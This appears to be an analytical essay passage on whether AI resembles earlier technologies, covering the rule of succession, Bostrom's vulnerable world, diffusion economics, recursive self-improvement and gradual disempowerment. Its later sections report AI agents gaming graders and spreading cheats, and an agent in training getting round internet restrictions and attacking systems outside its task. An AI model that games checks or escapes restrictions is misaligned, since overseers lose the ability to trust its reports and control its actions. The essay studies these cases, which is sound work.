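The same reasoning applies to inventions. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after an unbroken run of good results when nothing else is known. Let *p* be the unknown probability that an invention turns out harmless, and suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The probability of *n* harmless inventions in a row is *pⁿ*. Averaging over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1) for a run of *n*, and 1/(*n* + 2) for a run of *n* + 1. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next invention is harmless, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that it is harmful is therefore

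1/(*n* + 2).

After 20 harmless technologies in a row, this *rule of succession* still gives a 1 in 22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next one will be harmful. The chance that at least one of the next 21 will be harmful is exactly a half. Applied to the 81 peaceful years, the rule gives a 1 in 83 chance, or 1.2%, of nuclear war in the next year. That is about twice the average from the three risks in the table, because Laplace's starting assumption allows for much higher risks.

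If *h* of the *n* cases were harmful, the chance becomes (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The answer then depends heavily on the choice of reference class, a difficulty known as the *reference-class problem*. These invented tallies show how much:

| Inventions counted as comparable | Cases | Harmful | Chance that the next is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household appliances | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Major technologies | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
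| Major technologies, by a stricter standard of harm | 20 | 2 | 14% |
| Technologies that could kill much of humanity | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Technologies that outperform people at nearly all mental work | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A large set gives a precise answer, but that answer applies to AI only if AI resembles things like refrigerators. The items in a small set may resemble AI more closely, but then most of the answer comes from Laplace's starting assumption. The rule gives 50% for anything nobody has ever tried, so the 50% in the last row is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

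The rule also treats inventions as random draws from the same source, so a tally of them misses two changes over time. Later technologies tend to be more powerful than earlier ones, which would make the future more dangerous than the past. On the other hand, people have learned to test products and fix them.

### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball, as *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him, is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom accepts that the balls drawn so far have done people enormous good, but he worries that people keep drawing and have no way of putting a ball back.

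Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial programme can make, so a few governments could control the supply. Nobody knew this in advance. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physics had turned out differently and that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with materials from a hardware shop. Deterrence would then have been useless, because among billions of people someone would have been willing to do it. On this view, the restraint of the past 81 years depended partly on the luck that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

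This leads him to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they govern themselves very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so a black ball need not cause extinction.

One weakness is that "at some point" could be very far away. If one ball in 10,000 is black, people who keep drawing will almost certainly draw a black one eventually, but there is a 99% chance that the next 100 draws will all be safe. The history of technology can't show whether the share is one in 10,000 or zero, so the urn illustrates the danger but can't be used to estimate it.

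In the urn analogy, a ball's colour is also fixed, but the harm a technology does depends on what people already have. A method for making new viruses is much more dangerous in a world without vaccines. Slower invention could therefore leave people without the defences they need, which is the worry behind Deutsch's argument that survival depends on creating knowledge in time. This is a reason to choose the order of inventions carefully and to develop defences first where possible, but not to speed up all invention.

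The most serious objection is to Bostrom's remedy. He thinks preventing devastation in a vulnerable world would take far stronger global government and policing, perhaps including constant surveillance. A government with such powers might become a tyranny that nobody could remove, which would also be a permanent disaster. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and presents the remedy as necessary if the hypothesis is true. People who reject the remedy still have to explain how else to stop a weapon that anyone could make.

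### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Researchers often use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. The works justify the comparison mostly by the scale of the possible harm, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the rivalry between great powers. They also list large differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes much faster, and there is no shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

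Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because few of the works Hatz covers simply copy a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence and examine where they stop applying. Others draw lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand nuclear technology to an international body that would have controlled the dangerous materials and activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one of the studies concludes that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Rivals would probably see a proposal to freeze AI development the same way if it left one country ahead.

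Nuclear history also bears on the idea that a leading AI developer could stop and use its lead for safety work. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained important secrets despite strict security. Ord concludes that ideas from a secret AI project would leak about as fast, leaving little time for safety work if developers left it until the end.

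The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on verification. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but software is easy to copy and hide. Several of the works therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips, which few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them would do little about a finished model that someone has already stolen. Some researchers think these problems are manageable if governments prepare verification methods early.

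Hatz also notes that there has been only one nuclear age, so no amount of research can settle whether treaties, fear or luck kept the peace. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, perhaps because by then both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons. If so, governments may not agree on limits for AI until they feel similarly threatened by it.

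## AI as one more general-purpose technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for the similarity premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They reject nuclear weapons as a comparison for civilian AI and consider electricity a much better one. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to decide what it does to society, as with earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. They still expect AI to change most jobs. They present this view as their median forecast and admit that they can't be certain of it.

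Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that people can stay in charge of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that they defend these claims about speed and control with largely different arguments, so a reader can accept one and reject the other, as several of their critics do.

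### From capabilities to economic effects

A new AI capability changes the economy only after several slow steps. In the essay, *invention* means developing new methods, such as language models, *innovation* means turning them into products, and *diffusion* means the spread of those products through the economy. Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation in his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which list what holds up each stage:

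| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much users gain | Products that work in tests are unreliable in use |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
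| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions. The essay also describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

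Surveys can make AI seem more widespread than it is. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If people get 25% more done in those hours, the economy's output per hour rises by 0.125–0.875%.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in order to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, dates the first central power stations for electric lighting to 1881. Factories were much slower to use the new power for their machines. The figures below combine his with later ones from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies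 and Surges in Productivity*:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power in US factories |
| --- | --- |
| End of the 1880s | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts and belts, so the building no longer needed heavy walls to support them. It could have a single storey, with the machines arranged in the order the work required. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the others.

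But an owner had to build a new factory to get all this, and it rarely paid to replace an old one that still worked. Electricity from the regional utilities also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute this partly to changes in the labour market. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages were 50–70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier, and employers had more reason to use their workers well.

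Devine (1983) dates the first use of an electric motor in a factory to about 1884, so motors took roughly 35 years to provide half of factory power. An equal interval starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would end in 2057. David warned against such forecasts. He thought the history of electricity explained why a delay was unsurprising, but that nothing about a later technology's path was "foreordained", because it would depend on the choices of companies and governments.

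There are also reasons to expect AI to spread faster than motors did. Installing a chatbot requires no construction. AI of a given quality is also getting cheaper much faster than electric power did. The price of power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, and by about 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, even though factories were then switching quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that a developer can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people at once, which removes one old cause of delay. They think this makes diffusion only slightly faster, because the remaining causes of delay have little to do with the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks are obvious.

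### Code, releases and productivity in 2026

Software is the best place to look for fast diffusion, since programmers took up AI early and the product needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Among developers using every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, the increases were:

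| Measure | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | About 1,600% |
| Commits (batches of saved changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The gains continue to shrink after release. More new apps have appeared in three of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps has not risen. The study can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. Still, a seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30% more releases, which is strong evidence of a gap between capability and effect.

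Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by *weak links*, meaning steps that people still do at the old speed, such as reviewing code. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero if the two work only in fixed proportions and rises as they become interchangeable. The study estimates it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort, which is low. As a simplified example, let *A* be the amount of code, *H* the amount of human review, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

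*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, because the reviewers can't keep up. But if AI also doubles competent review, output doubles.

How quickly AI spreads therefore depends partly on whether people remain a weak link. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the blogger theahura (2026), argues that this is the only fundamental disagreement left. If AI can eventually do everything people can, including managing other AI systems, no human step remains to slow its spread. theahura thinks developers could get there by paying people to record themselves doing each job and training AI on the recordings. This is plausible for much office work, but it does not deal with steps that the law reserves for people, and customers would still need time to find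 and try new products.

The national figures look ordinary so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but partly because companies were spending heavily on building AI, which is different from benefiting from its use. Total employment has held up, though it has fallen among young workers in exposed jobs. These figures fit slow diffusion, but they are weak evidence that AI's eventual effect will be modest. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread, so the figures for 1904 would also have looked unimpressive.

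Other evidence suggests that AI is spreading quickly. By the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support. That was two years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas electric motors took about fifteen years to reach 5% of factory power. The comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it was, because the AI figure covers only one occupation and includes light use. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their guide that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million, and that fewer than 1% of users chose its "thinking" models on any given day. More than a billion people now use AI, so growth continued beyond the curious early users.

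The tasks that AI can finish have also become longer. In March 2025, a month before the essay came out, METR estimated that the best model could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around an hour. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, a condition that today's agents meet at least in part.

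Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, since their forecast never assumed that capabilities would stall. When some readers warmed to the essay after a disappointing OpenAI release in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. Because the forecast of slow diffusion doesn't depend on a stall, it is robust, but it will also be hard to test for many years. For now the evidence favours it, at least outside software. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in November in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), even called the way people are adopting generative AI boring.

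AI may also change how fast people invent things. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity until everybody had them, and then growth returned to its old rate. Dynamos kept growth up for longer because people built many further inventions around them, and microscopes did so by helping scientists make discoveries. If AI is like a microscope as well as a dynamo, it could affect research long before most companies have reorganised their work.

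### Capability, power and control

The claim that people will stay in control of AI begins with a distinction between *capability* and *power*. Narayanan and Kapoor use these two concepts in place of the vague idea of intelligence, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Capability is skill at tasks, and power is the ability to change one's surroundings. A highly capable program with no access to money, machines or networks has very little power. In their view, people also gain power from AI by using it as a tool, so AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, not with unaided people.

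They draw testable predictions from this. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, where enormous amounts of calculation let AI far outperform people. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander objected that evolution did not select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains are close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because people do not forecast with their brains alone, and better data, training and software keep improving their results. They think teams that use these aids already get nearly all the accuracy that the available information allows.

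Their answer works only as long as the person adds something. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Today the person adds almost nothing. A forecasting team that copied its AI's numbers would match the AI's accuracy but lose any way of noticing when the AI was wrong.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without relying on *alignment*, which means training AI systems to have the goals their developers intend. They consider alignment too unreliable to be the main defence, and prefer methods engineers already use for other dangerous or untrustworthy systems. An operator can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor and audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. In their guide, they write that controlling AI without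 alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expect companies to want control, since a system that takes instructions too literally would be a liability long before anyone trusted it to run a factory.

The essay argues against having a person approve every action an AI agent takes, because people in that position either approve everything without looking or lose business to a less careful competitor. This is correct but awkward for the essay's larger argument. Competition could weaken the other safeguards in the same way, because an agent with more access and fewer interruptions gets more done.

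*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true, and argues that technical work on alignment is urgent. The better reason to doubt the essay is that slow diffusion does little to protect people from a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that AI does good or harm only once people put it to use, and not while developers are still building it. This is right for hiring software or medical advice, but a laboratory can give its newest agents computers and network access while every hospital and law firm is still using older tools. In the OpenAI incident, agents attacked systems outside their task, and the speed at which the rest of the economy was adopting AI made no difference.

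The guide also concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to that. Amodei now gives it as his main reason for slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor would still reply that a better design does not by itself give an AI system money, laboratories or legal authority. Lacking these would limit how quickly the system could change the world, but less so if it could break into computers.

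### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in *resilience*, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts their proposals into four groups. Some protect democratic institutions, some build the technical and legal skills that any defence would need, some would help however AI turns out, and some make sense only if AI stays under human control. They do not argue for unregulated adoption, and the essay treats regulation as a possible aid to adoption. It gives the example of an American law from 2000 that helped online trade grow by making electronic signatures legally valid.

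"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, its term for attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The paper argues that if AI is a normal technology, such a policy would concentrate wealth and power, which it considers a greater worry than superintelligence. The policy would also leave everyone else unprepared, so the shock would be more sudden if the restrictions failed.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economics but not their view of risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he calls the essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI. He also lists what has been normal for past technologies: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a period of "safety chaos" before regulation caught up, as in coal mining and meatpacking. So even if the similarity premise is entirely true, it does not imply that AI's early years will go well. Thompson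 doubts the premise because cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets", whereas AI systems may improve themselves and develop dangerous abilities that their makers did not foresee. He thinks this may justify extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons were extraordinary and enormously costly, but governments could enforce them by guarding uranium. With AI, they say, freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so a government trying to stop the spread of capable models would need ever stricter controls on what people may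 publish. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later removed most of those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They would rather strengthen the likely targets. Programs that find security flaws have been better than unaided people for years and are free to download, and defenders became safer by adopting them. To guard against biological attacks, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' orders, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

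In their 2026 answer, they are more worried than in the original essay. They say that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They now consider testing models before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They also support audits and transparency rules, and complain that the federal government has done little about any of this. They expect governments that do not invest in resilience to be forced into harsher and less effective controls.

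Their definition suits misuse better than loss of control. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, but directly responsible when its own agents attack one. The speed limits Amodei wants Congress to legislate would therefore restrict the people who create the risk and go through the normal process. They would be extraordinary in only one of the three ways, by acting before the worst harm has happened. Even so, a limit on American companies alone might gain only a few months.

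Their approach also fits badly with the conclusion that people should adopt AI quickly. They expect AI to turn out tolerably well partly because hospitals, courts and factories will adopt it slowly, test it and change their rules along the way. Someone who cites electricity as a reason to hurry is citing a technology that was itself adopted slowly.

### The case for gradual adjustment

In September 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published a shorter defence of the similarity premise. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* argues that AI continues about ninety years of steady progress. Alan Turing worked on algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and researchers demonstrated machine learning in the 1950s. ITIF attributes AI's large recent gains to more data and cheaper computing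 rather than a fundamental breakthrough. It doubts that AI will matter as much as electricity, and expects people to manage its risks as they managed earlier ones, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements".

Some of this is already out of date. ITIF wrote that almost every complex field, including software and scientific research, still needed human oversight. Agents now do a day's programming without supervision, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. People still choose most of the problems, and AI alone still can't fix the plumbing, as ITIF remarked. But if progress needs only more data and computing, as ITIF believes, there is reason to expect it to continue, because companies can buy more of both.

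A long history of earlier work is also poor evidence that a technology's effects will arrive gradually. Physicists had studied radioactivity since 1896, but less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments did adjust their rules gradually afterward, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, 23 years after the bomb.

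## AI that may outperform people and act on its own

Critics of the similarity premise point to four main differences between AI and technologies such as electricity, fertiliser and even the atomic bomb. AI agents choose their own actions. AI can do research, including the research that produces better AI. It could take over the work that makes employers and governments depend on people. And a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to repair the damage. Until recently, most of this was speculation about machines nobody had built, but researchers can now study some of it in working systems.

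### Agents that choose their own actions

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees" (quoted in Henry Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, 2025). The comparison is not quite fair, because developers choose how to train an AI system, a control rabbits never had over people. But a weaker version of Vinge's point applies to agents that are far from superhuman, because the user sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, which may include some the user would have forbidden.

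The best-studied example is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Developers often train models by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. A model that passes the tests without doing the work gets the same reward. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models do this in more sophisticated ways. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but researchers at AI companies report similar behaviour.

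Google DeepMind, for example, gave 100 agents 71 unsolved mathematical problems to work on together. According to an account quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), they had correctly solved 37 of them in just under an hour when one agent found a flaw in the program that graded their answers. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library and then by direct messages. Within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Although the agents had been told not to cheat, 14% did, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. About a quarter of them reported the cheating.

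The largest experiments on how cheating spreads are by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, who ran 17 of them with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming exercises that included a faulty test. Their instructions told them not to get round the test and allowed them to report it, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work:

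| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only legitimate work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| Cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 70% |
| No teammates' work on the earlier problem, then a new problem | 32% |

The rows come from several experiments with different instructions, so some comparisons between them are rough. But the 4% and 94% figures come from a single experiment.

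Rare misbehaviour is much more dangerous when agents imitate each other. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of starting to cheat. If they act independently, the chance that ten or more cheat is less than one in a million. If every agent imitates the first one to cheat, there is a 63% chance that all 100 will. Agents may also misbehave together without imitating each other, since many are copies of one model. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that large groups of agents could suddenly change their behaviour, and recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family.

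Other results are more reassuring. One of Vaid's six models, Claude Opus 5.5, pointed out the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In Vaid's larger networks, warnings from agents that followed the rules also slowed the spread of cheating. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the Claude Code agent on the project 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. No cheating in 200 runs suggests a true rate below about 1.5%, but only for that agent in that project. Mawer attributes cheating more to the rules for accepting work than to the examples agents see. The tendency to cheat seems to depend heavily on the model and the setting, so developers can probably reduce it.

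One can also reply that people have always relied on agents that were not tools, such as employees, soldiers and companies, and have kept them roughly under control with audits, contracts and courts. These are better precedents for AI agents than the steam engine, and they suggest that control does not require perfect obedience. But a dishonest employee can't make a thousand copies of himself or work at a computer's speed, and a firm can usually find an auditor at least as clever as he is. Vinge's comparison would be relevant if auditors became much less capable than the AI agents they check.

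So far, the people in charge of AI systems have been able to stop them. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent in training got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models while it dealt with the problem. Being able to pause a system makes it like a tool in one important way, even if it has just done something its owner tried to prevent.

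### AI that does research on AI

AI can do some of the thinking involved in building more powerful AI systems and in working out how to control them. People made earlier inventions safer by studying them, and the inventions did not affect how fast that work went. CFCs, for example, did not help chemists make new gases while other chemists were measuring the ozone layer.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

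Whether an explosion happens depends on whether each generation of machines makes the next one easier or harder to build. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, which never exceeds five years however many generations there are. In practice some physical limit would stop the process, but perhaps only after many generations. If each generation instead takes 10% more time than the one before, because researchers have already used the easy ideas, the tenth takes more than two years, and there is no explosion even if AI does all the work. Good assumed something like the first case.

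Of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46% without human intervention by late 2026, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better choices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success also varied by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

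These percentages do not mean that AI does 46% of the research. Much of what remains is deciding what to study, and OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottleneck. If agents take over half of a 100-day project and do it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 days. If they take over 90% of it, it takes 19 days, and if they take over everything, it takes 10. Progress could therefore speed up only modestly for a long time and then quickly, as agents learn to do the last few kinds of work.

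The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But the estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the team includes other companies' models, and most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the result hard for others to check, even though METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

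Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That now looks too confident, though the intelligence explosion Good described has not begun either. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and computing power limits how many ideas anyone can test. The most hopeful reply to Good, which OpenAI makes, is that faster research need not be more dangerous, because an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. OpenAI also admits that nobody there yet knows how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it can't assume safety research will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

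Even if AI does the research, someone has to check it. In October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, or have a computer do it. No comparable procedure exists for checking a claim that a new AI system is safe, so a large volume of AI-generated safety research might be harder to trust than the same volume of theorems.

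People might also get worse at checking. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, examine a model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues in which AI erodes shared knowledge. When a doctor works through a hard case, she helps her patient and also adds a little to what other doctors know. If AI gives her the answer, the patient still benefits, but her colleagues learn nothing. In a simplified version, a fraction δ of shared knowledge becomes out of date each year, and people's effort *e* adds λ*e*. Knowledge then settles at

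*G* = λ*e*/δ,

so halving the effort eventually halves the knowledge. This resembles Henrich's account of how a shrinking group loses a skill, except that here the group stays the same size and stops practising.

Some evidence supports the first step. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. But programmers may have moved the same discussions elsewhere, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves. They also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend now that AI proves new theorems, although a proof will help people oversee AI only if some of them can still follow it.

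### What makes governments need people

Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, but these rights are only worth something if those who run the government and the economy respect them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these leaders have respected such rights partly because they needed people, and that AI could remove this need even if no AI system ever rebels.

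They first observe that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately control them through elections, courts and what they choose to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives people leverage, mostly because they can stop cooperating. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that refuses to shoot.

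In their account, people lose it through a series of sensible decisions. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. As wages become a smaller share of income, companies gain less from making things that ordinary people want. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, and it can staff its offices and police with machines. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want and believe. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain wealth can influence the laws that affect who gains wealth. All of this can happen without anyone intending the result or any AI system having a secret goal.

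Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 90 from people's work and spending and 10 from mines. A general strike could cost it 90% of its revenue, so it will concede a great deal to avoid one. If AI companies then start paying it another 900 a year, the same strike would threaten only 9% of its revenue. The government could afford to give people ten times what they pay in tax and still have as much left as before, but it would have lost one of its main reasons to be generous.

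Governments that live on oil are the nearest historical test. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make governments less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway stayed democratic and put its oil money into a public fund, but it already had strong institutions and a broad tax base when it found the oil. Its government also still needs people to do almost everything. The comparison suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a good deal.

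OpenAI's employees showed how much leverage workers can have in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within days. Three years later, OpenAI asked 101 people there to imagine trading part of their team for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40% of the team. The question was hypothetical and the sample was small, but a manager who would make that trade would presumably worry less about those employees resigning.

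Farrell replies that people lost this kind of control long ago. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that something like Vinge's transformation has been under way for two centuries, and that people already live among markets and bureaucracies, which are vast, inhuman systems that process information and are indifferent to individuals. A weaver whose pay collapsed in 1820 had almost no influence over the cotton market. Farrell counts large language models as another system of this kind, and wants social scientists to study how these models change relations between people.

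Farrell's account helps correct the idea that ordinary people control the world now. But Farrell also describes markets and bureaucracies as systems that "run on human beings". Officials can leak documents or refuse orders, and weavers eventually won the vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that no longer run on human beings, so the two accounts are compatible.

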